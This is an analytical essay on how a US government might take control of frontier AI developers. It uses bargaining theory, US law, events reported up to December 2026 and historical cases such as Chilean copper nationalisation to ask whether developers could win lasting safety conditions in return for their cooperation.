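# Bargaining for safety conditions when a government takes control of frontier AI developers

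## How a government can take control of AI developers, and where matters stood in December 2026

Frontier AI developers are the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI systems. In the United States the leading ones are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI. They employ the researchers who know how to train these systems, and they run or rent the data centres needed for training. They also hold the model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model, which anyone with access can copy. A government that wants decisive control over the technology has to gain access to those researchers, data centres and weights. Consolidation is any process by which it does so, from binding contracts and equity stakes to a single state programme. "The project" is the state-controlled AI programme that results.

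A government can often buy or commandeer buildings and chips, but cooperation is harder to secure. It needs experienced researchers to keep coming to work, managers to hand over systems in working order, Congress to vote the funds, and perhaps allied countries to ship equipment. For a time, those who can provide this cooperation can ask for something in return, such as a safety condition. A safety condition is a limit, duty or oversight right concerning AI risk that the government accepts in exchange for something it needs. AI risk covers systems that act against their developers' intentions and systems that help people build weapons or break into computer networks.

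Advice and voluntary pledges can be mistaken for safety conditions. A developer obtains a safety condition if, for example, it agrees to give the project its model weights and the government in return binds itself to let outside inspectors test every new model before officials use it. If the developer only sends the president's staff a paper recommending outside inspection, it has given advice, which the staff may ignore without consequence. If it promises to hire inspectors for its own models, it has made a voluntary pledge, and the government has given up nothing.

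A limit on use is more like a safety condition. A contract may forbid the customer to use a model for mass surveillance, for example, and a government may accept that term because it wants the model badly enough. Developers can therefore bargain for such limits. But the limits apply to what officials do with a finished model, and don't cover how the project trains the next one, tests it and keeps it inside its test environment.

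### From contracts to seizure

The forms of consolidation differ in how much agreement they need from a developer's owners, and procurement terms need the most. A department that buys AI services can write demands into the contract, such as security standards, background checks on staff or access for its own testers. The developer can freely refuse and lose the sale if the sale is small, but refusal becomes expensive once government work makes up much of its income. In *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?*, Kalash (2026) lists dependence on procurement among the ways in which nationalisation begins well short of any seizure, along with subsidies, export controls, the allocation of computing power and national-security vetoes.

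An equity stake makes the government a part-owner. The second Trump administration has bought into private companies on an unprecedented scale. CBS News's *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses* takes its count from the Cato Institute, a think tank, whose analyst Tad DeHaven added that Congress had approved none of the stakes. The best-known stake is in the chipmaker Intel. According to Yeni Şafak's *Trump seriously considering US equity stake in Nvidia, report says*, the government converted $8.9 billion it had awarded to Intel but not yet paid into a 9.9 per cent stake. The stake is passive, meaning the government does not use it to direct the company, and such a holding falls well short of consolidation. By contrast, a golden share, like the one Washington obtained in US Steel, typically gives its holder a veto over particular company decisions, however little the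 holder has invested.

It can be hard to tell whether a company has freely consented. In August 2025 Trump called for the resignation of Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan. Days later he announced the investment and said he had suggested it to Tan, who agreed. Nobody ordered Intel to accept the investment, but the earlier call for Tan's resignation very likely influenced the decision.

A government can issue a compulsory order without the owners' agreement, and the owners keep the company. The order tells the company to accept the government's contract and to serve the government before other customers. The company must comply if a statute backs the order.

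A government can merge several developers into one project, putting their staff, models and computing power under a single management. People who expect this are usually thinking of the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the atomic bomb during the Second World War. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, predicted an AI version of it in a much-discussed essay. The owners might agree to a merger because the terms are good, or because officials have warned them of the consequences of refusing.

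In an outright seizure, the government takes possession of the company or its assets without needing the owners' agreement, and argues about the price afterwards. It gets the buildings, chips and weights, but the researchers can resign, so even the most forcible form of control leaves something to bargain over.

### What US law allows

The US government's main tool for compulsory orders is the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law from the Korean War. Three of its parts, or titles, remain in use, as the Congressional Research Service explains in *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026). Title I lets the president require companies to accept government contracts for materials and services and put them ahead of other work. Title III funds companies that expand production needed for the country's defence, through loans, guarantees, purchases and subsidies. Title VII contains definitions and smaller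 powers, including a procedure for voluntary agreements between the government and private industry.

To use Title I, the president has to find that the material is scarce, critical and essential to national defence, and that the government cannot meet its needs in another way without badly disrupting the civilian market. Advanced chips could fit that description fairly easily. Model weights fit it poorly, because copying a model costs almost nothing and takes nothing away from existing customers. Government lawyers might argue that the scarce resource is the service of running the model or adapting it to military work. Even if a court agreed, a Title I order would require the company to fill a contract but would not put officials in charge of the company.

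The Act originally let the government requisition property, but Congress soon let that power expire with several of the original sections, as the Conference Board notes in *Reauthorization of Defense Production Act*. Most of the remaining powers lapsed on 30 September 2025. The law firm Haynes Boone judged in *Defense Production Act Lapse* that contractors would feel the loss most through the priority ratings that agencies put on defence orders. In November 2025 Congress restored the Act until 30 January 2026, and it later extended it to 30 September 2026 and then to 11 December 2026.

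That last extension is a single sentence in a stopgap spending law, placed between a food-aid programme and the fees under the Toxic Substances Control Act (Congressional Record, 2026). The Senate passed the law by 90 votes to 6 and the House by 370 to 48, as GovConWire reported in *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts* (2026). The Defense Production Act has come to depend for its renewal on these must-pass bills, which most legislators do not want to see fail. A president who wants to use Title I to pressure AI developers has to keep asking Congress to renew it.

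*Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (Congressional Research Service, 2025) lists four provisions of the Act that never expire, including the procedure for voluntary agreements. Trump invoked that procedure for munitions in June 2026, during the war with Iran. A Pentagon official quoted in CBS News' *Trump invokes Defense Production Act to boost weapons manufacturing* said the aim was to get companies to solve supply problems together. If the Act's other provisions lapsed again, a president could still use the procedure to organise an industry, but only with the companies' consent.

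A pending House bill, H.R. 7688, would renew the Act until September 2031 and limit Title I to national emergencies, natural disasters and public health emergencies. The House Committee on Financial Services approved it 41 to 0 in April 2026. The restriction looks weak for AI, since the president declares national emergencies.

For anything beyond orders and money, a president is constrained by the Supreme Court's 1952 ruling in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*. During the Korean War, Harry Truman ordered his commerce secretary to take over most of the country's steel mills to head off a strike. The companies sued, and the Court held that the president could not seize the mills without authority from Congress or the Constitution. Justice Robert Jackson's concurring opinion has become the usual guide to such cases. It says a president's power is greatest when Congress has authorised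 the act, doubtful when Congress has been silent, and weakest when the president acts against Congress's will. A president who seized an AI developer by decree would therefore be in one of the weaker positions, but would be in the strongest if Congress first passed a statute authorising the seizure.

It also protects software less well than steel mills. A court can order officials to return a mill or model weights, but it has no easy way to make sure they keep no copy of the weights.

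The Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution requires a government that takes private property for public use to pay just compensation, which courts usually measure by market value. This is a serious obstacle to taking over the largest developers, since Google and Meta are each worth more than a trillion dollars and their AI laboratories are closely integrated with the rest of the business. However, the compensation is money paid to the owners, and it does not give anyone the right to inspect a model or halt a training run.

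The project would also need its own funding. The stopgap law bars the Defense Department from using its appropriations to start any project that was not funded in the previous fiscal year. Officials could use existing programmes to fund some AI work, but Congress would have to vote to fund a large new project.

### Control that grows by steps

Cheng and Katzke, two researchers in AI governance, criticise Aschenbrenner's picture of one national project. They argue that the government will take control gradually, which they call soft nationalisation. They note that private American companies lead the field and that their systems will come to matter for military power. The US government has treated technological superiority as a priority for decades, so it will want more say over the developers as the systems improve. It can usually get that say without full ownership. Officials can demand oversight,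 vet staff and customers, set security rules, restrict what developers publish, steer computing power or buy shares, and they can tighten each measure over time. Cheng and Katzke expect officials to combine these measures as needed to meet the security worry of the moment, and to keep full nationalisation as a last resort.

Total nationalisation is a last resort because American politicians tend to credit private competition for the country's lead in AI and are reluctant to regulate the industry, let alone own it. Taking an AI laboratory from a trillion-dollar corporation would also wreck the parent company's plans, hurt its shareholders and provoke fierce resistance in court and in Congress. These ordinary political concerns matter less as officials become more frightened. A government convinced that superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, would settle the balance of power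 between states might quickly find the legal authority and the money. Cheng and Katzke accept that total nationalisation could happen in the right circumstances, but think it less likely than the gradual course.

The record up to December 2026 includes equity stakes, voluntary agreements and new task forces but no seizure, which fits their account fairly well. This is limited support, because events before a sudden takeover would probably look much the same.

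If control does grow by steps, bargaining becomes harder. In a single takeover the government has to negotiate, because it needs the weights, the staff, the data centres and the appropriation at about the same time, and the people who control them know that this is when to name their terms. Under soft nationalisation that moment may never come. An agency might ask a developer for early access to a model so that it can run tests, a year later for security clearances for the staff who work on military versions, and later still for a say over which customers may have the strongest model. The developer agrees each time because the request is modest and refusing it would mean a public quarrel with the government over something small. By the time a reasonable observer would call the arrangement a state project, the developer may have handed over most of what it could have traded.

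Gradual control does, however, give developers and legislators repeated small opportunities to ask for safety conditions, because contracts come up for renewal and statutes expire. A right of inspection that also covers later models could be easier to include in an early request. But someone would have to see where these steps are leading and be willing to start a fight before the stakes seem high enough to justify one. Cheng and Katzke's account gives little reason to expect that, because each step responds to a particular security concern and officials never have to announce an overall plan.

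### The position in December 2026

The US government has not taken over a frontier AI developer, so evidence about what bargaining can achieve has to come from theory, comparable cases in other industries and periods, and disputes short of a takeover. One such dispute is between Anthropic and the Defense Department over limits on the use of Anthropic's models.

The most visible agreement between the government and the developers is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump signed on 29 September 2026 with executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. ("Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI, and he ordered federal agencies to adopt it the same day.) The two-page text describes four layers of control (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Companies should monitor their models' capabilities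 and alignment (the degree to which a model does what its developers intend) during training and deployment. An internal team should check that the monitoring works, an outside auditor should check it independently, and an independent board committee should oversee the whole process and ensure that the company fixes any faults. The Accord is voluntary, though Trump called it morally binding, and he told reporters that AI firms should police themselves.

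On 3 December members of the administration's AI task force met the companies, with SpaceX now in xAI's place, and set dates, according to a White House statement quoted in CNA (2026). By 31 December 2026 each company is to form its internal team, hire its external auditor and announce a process for internal controls, including controls that keep models from entering computer systems in unexpected ways. By 31 January 2027 the companies are to have minimum internal standards in place. They also "will aim to" have their board committees meet by that date to review compliance, which is softer wording than the statement used for the other items.

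Dates make a pledge easier to check, and an outside auditor with real access could find serious faults. But the Accord contains no safety condition in the sense defined above, because the duties fall on the companies and the government has accepted no limit on its own conduct in return for anything. The signatories acknowledged that it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law, but such a law might again bind only private developers. The four layers also assume a company with a board and a hired auditor, and a project run inside a government department might have neither.

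The administration has also set up two bodies to deal with AI. On 4 October Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence (CBS News, *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*, 2026). The Justice Department created a separate task force by a memorandum of 13 October and made it public on 5 November. According to the National Law Review, the task force coordinates criminal and civil enforcement involving AI, serves as the department's main point of contact with Clayton's Force, and advises on legislation that promotes innovation "without burdensome regulation". The memorandum's stated purpose is to protect America's lead from misuse by foreign states, criminals and fraudsters. Coordination of this kind gives developers an identifiable counterpart if they want to negotiate, though one instructed to put leadership in the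 technology first. It does not give officials control over any developer.

Talks about ownership have gone further than talks about seizure. In June 2026, Chen relayed reports in *The Trump administration is reportedly in talks about taking a stake* that the administration was discussing a stake in OpenAI, with the details still open. Kalash put the figure under discussion at 5 per cent. In late November, Trump also mused publicly about a stake in Nvidia, whose chips most developers depend on, but officials told the news outlet Semafor that he had not yet raised this with the company.

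A 5 per cent stake would not give a government decisive control. Kalash sees its main attraction to a developer as political insurance, since giving up a small slice of equity may cost less than punitive regulation or a forced break-up. Kalash also acknowledges that a government that profits from a developer's growth has a reason to investigate it less aggressively, which is a worry for safety. To counter this, Kalash proposes putting the shares in a separate fund with no voting power, and asking companies that receive public support to accept model-safety testing and deposit their safety documentation with a third party. These duties would be useful, but they again bind companies, whereas a safety condition has to bind the government.

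Discontent about the cost of living gave Democrats control of Congress in the November 2026 elections, according to Playtech's *OpenAI ar vrea să influențeze politicile pentru alegerile prezidențiale*, a Romanian article about OpenAI's political plans. AI was not a leading campaign issue, but opposition to new data centres mattered in a number of races and came from voters of both parties. The new members take their seats on 3 January 2027, so the outgoing Congress was responsible for the December deadline for government funding and the Defense Production Act. From January, a Republican president who wants a statute to authorise a takeover, or money to run a project, will need Democratic votes, and legislators whose votes decide the outcome can ask for terms.

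## What leverage is and how it can be measured

Leverage is the ability to obtain a concession because the other side would be worse off without one's cooperation. A party usually needs it to get terms from a government. Whether an AI developer has leverage depends on what the government would do if the developer refused to cooperate, and how much worse off the government would be as a result. What a party gets if the talks fail is its outside option, and a government with a good outside option has little reason to concede anything.

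Under this definition, influence, prestige, moral authority and legal rights are not leverage by themselves. An adviser who convinces the president has influence, and may achieve more than any bargainer, but the president loses nothing by ignoring her next time. A famous scientist who stopped training models ten years ago has prestige, but the project would run just as well without him. Any moral authority he has becomes leverage only when it moves people the project needs, such as researchers who would resign if he asked. Legal rights give leverage to the extent that using them would harm the government's interests. A lawsuit that delays the handover of model weights for six months could do a great deal of harm.

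Size and wealth are also poor guides to leverage. Schelling (1956) argued in *An Essay on Bargaining* that skill, money and military strength are not always advantages, and that a party can gain from being visibly unable to give way. A buyer whose board has authorised up to $16,000 for a house, and cannot meet again for months, can hold out for that price more convincingly than a buyer free to pay more.

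### Splitting the gain

The usual way to put numbers on leverage comes from Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*. He considered two people who could both gain by cooperating, and asked how much each should expect to get. Let u₁ and u₂ be what the two sides get from an agreement, and d₁ and d₂ what they get without one. Nash's solution is the agreement that gives the highest value of

(u₁ − d₁) × (u₂ − d₂).

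The chosen agreement is the one that maximizes the product of the two sides' gains over their outside options. A very lopsided agreement has a small product because one side's gain is close to zero.

Nash proved that the product rule is the only one that meets four conditions. The parties should not settle for one agreement if another would be better for both. Parties in identical positions should gain equally. Ruling out agreements the parties would not have chosen should not change which one they choose. Their choice also should not depend on the units used to measure each side's satisfaction.

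Now suppose that a project is worth V = 100 to the government with a developer's cooperation and g = 60 without it. The government can also impose a penalty p on a developer that refuses. If the developer obtains concessions worth c, the government ends up with V − c, which is V − g − c more than it would have alone. The developer gains c and also escapes the penalty, so it is better off by c + p. The product of the two gains is largest when they are equal, which gives

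c = (V − g − p) / 2.

With no penalty, the developer can obtain concessions worth 20, half of the 40 that its cooperation adds. A penalty of 20 reduces this to 10, and a penalty of 40 reduces it to zero. These totals include everything the developer gets from the deal, so if it takes a fee worth 15 in the no-penalty case, it has only 5 left for safety conditions.

The formula depends on strong assumptions. Nash assumed that both sides were equally skilled and fully informed about each other's preferences. He also assumed that neither could affect the other's welfare without consent, which rules out penalties. He extended the theory to threats only later, in *Two-Person Cooperative Games* (1953). The example further assumes that both sides keep their word and that the government loses nothing by punishing the developer. Its most important assumption is that the government loses exactly as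 much from a concession as the developer gains.

The equal split is also open to dispute. *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem* (Kalai and Smorodinsky, 1975) shows that a different set of conditions leads to a different solution, although the two solutions agree in an example this simple. The economist Rasmusen gives a more intuitive reason to expect a split close to even, which is that whoever has the bigger share loses more if the talks break down and so has less incentive to be tough.

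Nobody can observe V or g directly, and both sides have reason to mislead. Officials will overstate how well they could manage without the developer, and the developer will understate it. The best evidence is probably how far the next-best model lags behind, how long a switch would take, and whether officials are already talking to other suppliers. Any estimate also needs a date, because g tends to rise as the project acquires its own models and staff.

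### Conditions that cost the government little

Money is worth roughly as much to the side that receives it as to the side that gives it up, but this is often not true of safety conditions. Nash's barter example shows how such differences in value create joint gains. Jack has a pen worth 1 to him and 10 to Bill, and Bill has a book worth 2 to him and 4 to Jack. In Nash's solution, Jack trades the pen, a toy and a knife for four of Bill's things. Jack's three goods are worth only 4 to him but 20 to Bill, and that difference accounts for almost all of the joint gain.

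A safety condition can work like the pen. Suppose that inspectors would barely slow the project down, while the developer cares a great deal about preventing an accident, so that each unit of cost to the government is worth four units to the developer. Nash's rule then gives these results:

| Penalty for refusing | Concession when cost equals value | Cost to the government when value is four times cost | Value to the developer in that case |
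|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 20 | 80 |
| 20 | 10 | 17.5 | 70 |
| 40 | 0 | 15 | 60 |

A penalty of 40, which eliminated the developer's leverage before, now leaves it with conditions worth 60. The government would need a penalty of 160 to get the developer's cooperation without granting any conditions.

This is the most encouraging result in the theory for anyone who wants safety conditions, but it holds only if the developer values safety that highly; one interested mainly in revenue would ask for revenue instead. The choice of condition also matters, because officials may give up almost nothing by granting outside testers a week's access, but could lose most of what they wanted from the project by granting a right to halt training.

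### Patience

Nash's rule leaves out the haggling. In 1982 the economist Ariel Rubinstein modelled it as a series of offers: one party proposes a division, the other accepts or makes a counter-offer, and they carry on with no fixed end. As Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein (1989), in *Noncooperative Models of Bargaining*, explain in their survey, the outcome depends on how patient each party is. Whoever makes an offer has to give the other side only as much as it could get by refusing and waiting. An impatient party gets less out of waiting, so it accepts less now. If the offers follow one another quickly, the first party's share of the gain is

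ρ₂ / (ρ₁ + ρ₂),

where ρ₁ and ρ₂ are the rates at which the two parties lose value through delay. Equally patient parties split the gain evenly. If delay hurts the government at three times the rate at which it hurts the developer, the developer gets three quarters of the 40, or 30. With the rates reversed it gets 10. The two sides agree at once in this model, so impatience weakens a party even if no delay ever happens.

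The model also gives Nash's rule a firmer basis. *The Nash Bargaining Solution in Economic Modelling* (Binmore, Rubinstein and Wolinsky, 1986) showed that the outcome of haggling approaches Nash's solution as the pressure to settle, whether from impatience or from the risk that talks will collapse, becomes very small.

But the same line of work raises a problem for the formula. Binmore, Shaked and Sutton (1989), in *An outside option experiment*, complained that economists had often put outside options into Nash's rule naively. On their analysis, the option of leaving has no effect on the deal unless a party would actually leave. Suppose the government gets nothing while the talks last, and can get its 60 only by breaking them off. Two equally patient parties would otherwise split the 100 evenly. Since the government could leave with 60, the developer has to give it 60 but no more, and keeps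 40, twice what the formula predicts. In their experiment, this approach predicted outcomes well compared with the conventional one. Ray and Vohra (2024) similarly treat the deals a party could strike with somebody else as limits on the outcome, rather than as amounts to subtract before splitting the gain.

The formula still applies if the government receives its 60 throughout the dispute, for instance by running the project on an older model. A developer should therefore want to know whether the project can continue during a dispute. By the same reasoning, penalties that begin while the parties are still negotiating should weaken a developer more than penalties that would follow a final breakdown. The theory isn't settled, however. Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein note that John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten used a somewhat different model and reached very different conclusions about outside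 options.

### One holder or several

The example so far has only one developer. If two could do the job equally well and the government needs only one, it loses almost nothing when either refuses. For each developer, g is then close to 100, and the concession it can obtain is close to zero. If they refuse together, g falls back to 60 and they recover the 20. They would have to divide a payment, but a right of outside inspection can satisfy both, so safety conditions suit joint bargaining better than money does. However, each could win a large contract by giving in while the other holds out.

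The Defense Department took advantage of having other suppliers in February 2026, when Anthropic was refusing to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The department was talking to Google and OpenAI about classified work, and xAI had just agreed to work with it, according to Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in ‘solidarity’ with Anthropic*. The employees' letter, quoted in Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* (2026), accused the Pentagon of "trying to divide each company with fear that the other will give in". It had more than 450 signatures by the time of Engadget's report. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s Feud With Pentagon Mushrooms Into Broader Battle* (2026) reported that a coalition of unions and other groups representing workers at Amazon, Microsoft and Google's parent company, Alphabet,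 also urged those companies to refuse the department's demands. The workers understood the problem, but they could not refuse on their companies' behalf, so their appeals alone did little to worsen the government's outside option.

Competition may still leave a replaceable developer with something. Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein discuss a seller with one item and two buyers who value it equally. The government is in the seller's position, and two competing developers are in the buyers'. If the buyers bid against each other freely, the seller gets the whole gain. Another standard rule, the Shapley value, gives each party its average contribution, which leaves each buyer a sixth of the gain. For a gain of 40, each developer would get between nothing and about 7.

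Holders whose contributions complement each other are in a much stronger position. Suppose the project needs both a developer's model and an ally's chipmaking equipment, and its value falls from 100 to 60 if either is missing. Each holder can then block the whole gain of 40. If each bargains separately with the government and takes half of whatever gain is left after the other's share, the two holders and the government each get about 13. Together the holders get about 27, whereas a single negotiator acting for both would get 20. Horn and Wolinsky (1988) found the same pattern in *Worker Substitutability and Patterns of Unionisation*, which models a firm and two groups of workers. The groups form one union if they can replace each other, and separate unions if the firm needs both.

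The outcome gets harder to predict as the number of parties that can block a deal grows. Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein describe a three-party example, due to Avner Shaked, in which all three must consent. If the parties are patient enough, any division can be an equilibrium.

### Threats that nobody believes

The formula assumes that the government would carry out the penalty. Suppose officials threaten to ban a developer from all government work, but several agencies rely on its models, so the ban would lower the government's payoff by 30. If the developer refuses anyway, officials can grant concessions worth 20 and end up with 80, do without the developer and end up with 60, or impose the ban and end up with 30. The developer can work out in advance that officials would do better to yield than to impose the ban, so the threat doesn't change the terms.

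Schelling argues that a party making such a threat has no incentive to carry it out, either before the event or after. The threat fails unless the party can change its own incentives and make the change visible. Developers have the same problem. For example, a developer that gets most of its income from government contracts will struggle to convince anyone that it would give them up over an inspection clause.

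Reputation can make a threat believable, and it favors the government, which deals with many suppliers. The government can argue that yielding to one would mean yielding to them all, so punishing one may be worthwhile as a warning to the rest, even if the punishment also harms the government. A developer can instead limit its own ability to concede. Schelling describes union leaders who stir up their members before wage talks so that they can't settle for less. Similarly, a chief executive whose best researchers have publicly promised to resign if the project drops outside testing can truthfully say that she can't concede the point. If both sides bind themselves, though, they may fail to reach a deal that would have suited them both.

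Even a believable threat isn't always useful. If a penalty worsens the government's and the developer's outside options by the same amount, Nash's rule still gives a concession of 20.

### Whether a race weakens the government

A government that thinks a rival state is close behind will expect delay to hurt it, which weakens its bargaining position in Rubinstein's model. The race may also lower g, since a second-best model is worth less if using it means falling behind the rival. But fear of the rival can also make coercion easier, because officials will accept greater losses to get their way, and Congress and the courts may be slower to stop them.

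Suppose the race lowers g from 60 to 40. With no penalty, the concession rises from 20 to 30. If the race also lets officials use a previously unavailable penalty of 20, the concession falls back to 20, and a larger penalty leaves the developer worse off than it would have been without the race. A developer that fears the rival's victory as much as officials do has an even weaker bargaining position, because it would also fear the consequences of its own refusal.

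The balance of leverage probably depends on how quickly a government can get what it needs by force. A race gives little leverage to those who hold only chips or weights, which officials might seize within days. Seizure does not make researchers willing to work, so a government in a hurry may prefer to make concessions to them.

Companies have already cited the race in their dealings with Washington. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) quotes a submission in which OpenAI proposed a voluntary partnership with the federal government and warned that a patchwork of AI rules could undermine American leadership. Google asked for federal law to override state laws on frontier models. The paper describes such requests as pleas for regulatory relief in exchange for voluntary cooperation. If that reading is fair, the companies believed the race gave them leverage and tried to use it to get fewer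 rules.

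## Why leverage falls once a project has what it needs

A government that takes control of AI development keeps hiring, buying chips and training models while it bargains, so each month it needs outside holders of these resources a little less. If a holder cooperates in exchange for a promise, the government benefits early but doesn't have to keep the promise until later, when it needs the holder less. The argument that such promises are unsafe has four premises.

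1. The government needs something now, and whoever holds it can refuse.
2. The holder can hand it over for good, or the government can find a replacement.
3. The handover comes before the government's promise falls due.
4. After the handover, nobody can make the government keep the promise.

The holder can therefore count only on what is already in place at the handover. The government may still keep its word, because officials agree with the condition or don't want a reputation for cheating, but the holder can no longer punish them for breaking it. A signed promise to allow inspections is not enough, because the government could break it after the handover. Inspectors who are already at work, on a budget that the project's managers don't control, are much harder to get rid of.

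### How fast the terms worsen

In the earlier example with no penalty, the project was worth 100 to the government with the developer's cooperation and 60 without it, so the developer could obtain half the difference, or 20. Now let the value without the developer rise steadily from 60 to 95 over 14 months, as the project hires researchers and trains its own models:

| Month | Value to the government without the developer | Concession the developer can obtain |
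|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 20 |
| 4 | 70 | 15 |
| 8 | 80 | 10 |
| 12 | 90 | 5 |
| 14 | 95 | 2.5 |

The developer loses 1.25 for every month it waits. The 14 months are illustrative, since no such project exists and nobody knows how quickly one would catch up.

The table gives the terms of a new deal struck in each month, but earlier deals are also at risk. Suppose the developer cooperates from the start in return for a promise worth 20, due in month 14. By then the government would concede only 2.5 for the developer's continued cooperation, so officials have a reason to reopen the terms, and the developer could lose 17.5 of the promised 20.

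Assuming a steady decline in leverage is probably too optimistic for model weights. If the developer hands them over in month 4, and this alone raises the value the government can get without the developer from 70 to 90, the concession the developer can obtain drops from 15 to 5 in a day.

The government may also gain by stalling. Each month of delay reduces the concessions it has to make by 1.25, so it does better to wait if a month's delay harms the project by less than that. A developer that expects officials to wait will have to accept less at the outset. A government that fears a rival state can't wait as long.

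Late leverage still has some value. A concession that is a loss of only 2.5 to the government can be worth 10 to a developer that cares a great deal about safety, so a holder who bargains late should ask for conditions that officials would give up little to grant.

### Hold-up

Economists call it hold-up when one side reopens the terms after the other has made an investment or transfer it can't take back. Klein, Crawford and Alchian (1978), in *Vertical Integration, Appropriable Rents, and the Competitive Contracting Process*, explain it with a printing press. The owner installs the press for a publisher at an agreed rent of $5,500 a day, which just covers $1,500 in running costs and $4,000 to pay off the press. But once the press is installed, the next-best customer would pay only $3,500. The publisher can plead hard times and push the rent down almost to that figure, because the owner would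 still do better to accept than to switch customers. With no other customer at the site, the publisher could push the rent down to about $2,500, which covers the running costs and the $1,000 a day the press would earn if the owner moved it.

Many customers might have bid for the press before the owner signed a contract and installed it, but only one or two are left afterwards. Klein and colleagues quote the economist Oliver Williamson's phrase for this problem, "ex post small numbers opportunism".

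A developer that gives the project its weights differs from the press owner in two ways. It keeps its own copy, so it can go on serving its other customers. It also can no longer withhold the weights from the project. The press owner can at least threaten to remove the press, but nobody can be confident of removing a copy of the weights from a government computer.

Klein and colleagues think a court-enforced contract is often an expensive remedy, since the parties have to foresee what might go wrong, detect violations and then litigate. Businesses therefore also rely heavily on the threat of ending future dealings with a customer who cheats. That threat works reasonably well on a publisher who will need presses for years, but it should work much less well on a government that expects never to need this developer again.

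Contracts also leave some decisions open. *The Costs and Benefits of Ownership* (Grossman and Hart, 1986) defines ownership as the right to make those decisions. If a contract between a publisher and a printer covers one print run, and the publisher later wants another, the owner of the press decides whether to print it. In Grossman and Hart's theory, this right gives the owner a larger share of the gains when the parties bargain again.

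Suppose a developer hands its systems to the project on condition that outsiders test every new model. A year later, the project sets thousands of copies of an old model to work together. That may be more dangerous than a new model, but the contract covers only new ones, and the government owns the computers. A developer might also ask officials to promise that they'll interfere with safety staff only when they must. Grossman and Hart's theory gives a reason to distrust that promise too. It holds that an owner can't commit to intervening selectively, because nobody could list the powers in question in advance.

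In their model, the parties still reach an efficient decision whenever they renegotiate. The harm comes earlier, when each side invests too little because it expects the other to take part of the return. But the model includes only the two parties' costs and benefits. An AI accident could hurt many people who have no part in the renegotiation, so an outcome that suits both parties could still be bad.

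### The obsolescing bargain

In *Sovereignty at Bay* (1971), the economist Raymond Vernon described a similar process, which he called the obsolescing bargain, between multinational companies and the governments of the countries where they invest. A company that is thinking of opening a mine can go to another country, so the government offers it generous terms. Once the company has dug the mine and built a smelter, it can't move them, and local engineers learn the work. The government then has less reason to be generous, and it raises taxes, demands a share of the company or takes the mine.

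In the well-known case of Chilean copper, American companies had run the country's largest mines for decades when Eduardo Frei's government decided to buy into them. In 1967 the state bought 51 per cent of Kennecott's El Teniente mine for $80 million, and Kennecott received lower taxes and a contract to keep managing it. In January 1968, *Case History* (Baklanoff 1968) presented Chile as a country that had reconciled nationalism with foreign investment, though Baklanoff thought the accommodation precarious. The following year Anaconda, the other large American company, agreed to sell 51 per cent of its main mines.

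These terms did not last. In July 1971, under Salvador Allende, Chile's Congress voted unanimously to nationalise the large mines outright. In October the comptroller general deducted what the government regarded as excess profits in earlier years from the companies' compensation, and concluded that Chile owed the two companies nothing for their biggest mines. Copper brought in about half of Chile's foreign exchange and paid for roughly a sixth of the national budget. By 1971 many of the mines' engineers and managers were Chilean. Without people who could run the mines, a government that relied on them so heavily could hardly have risked taking them over.

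The case doesn't prove Vernon right, since Allende had also campaigned on nationalisation. *Political Economy of Foreign Direct Investment in Latin America* criticises research on foreign investment for this kind of omission, saying that it looks at external constraints on governments but has no coherent account of domestic politics. The unanimous vote shows that support for nationalisation went well beyond Allende's coalition, but not how much of that support came from the companies' weaker position and how much from resentment of them.

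The military government that overthrew Allende in 1973 kept the mines but agreed on compensation with both companies the next year, probably in part because it wanted foreign credit. Chile still had a use for foreign lenders and investors, so the prospect of future business gave the companies some leverage.

Chile's bargains took years to decay. Britain lost its strong early position in the wartime atomic project faster, and an AI developer could lose its leverage faster still, because transferring model weights could take only hours.

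### Where technology keeps changing

Copper suits Vernon's theory unusually well, because a mine can't move and its technology changes slowly. AI developers are different, so the premise that a government can take over or replace what it needs has to be tested on other industries. Kobrin (1987) ran such a test in *Testing the bargaining hypothesis in the manufacturing sector in developing countries*, surveying large American manufacturers by post and assembling data on 563 of their subsidiaries in 49 developing countries. He measured who had won the bargain by the share of the subsidiary that the American parent owned. This was a reasonable choice, because host governments often pressed for local partners. In the survey, 57 per cent of respondents gave government persuasion as a motive for joint ventures in developing countries.

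Kobrin used a Tobit regression, a statistical method for outcomes that have a ceiling, because a parent can't own more than 100 per cent of a subsidiary, however strong its bargaining position. The same method could be used to estimate demand for a stadium that often sells out.

He found that the results followed the bargaining power of companies and governments, as Vernon's approach implies. But in manufacturing, the bargain had no inherent tendency to decay. Power could shift to the host government where the technology was mature and the subsidiary had few links to the parent's operations elsewhere. Where technology kept changing and companies spread production across countries, the bargain decayed very slowly, and the companies' power might even grow. Research spending had a stronger influence than international integration, but the two tended to go together (the correlation was 0.55),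 which makes their effects hard to separate.

Brazil and Mexico supplied a third of the observations, but allowing for this changed little. Measuring a company's success by its ownership share is a bigger weakness. Kobrin notes that a 60 per cent stake is a poor result if the company wanted 100 per cent and the government wanted it to have 50, but a good one if they wanted 66 and 40. He also compared industries rather than following individual bargains over time, so his conclusion about decay is partly an inference. Ownership shares give no direct evidence on whether a government would keep a promise about safety.

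The oil industry supports the same conclusion, though. Oil companies recovered some of their power when deepwater drilling and other difficult methods made their technology scarce again. Kobrin notes that Vernon had allowed for firms regaining their initial advantage when an industry's technology became more demanding.

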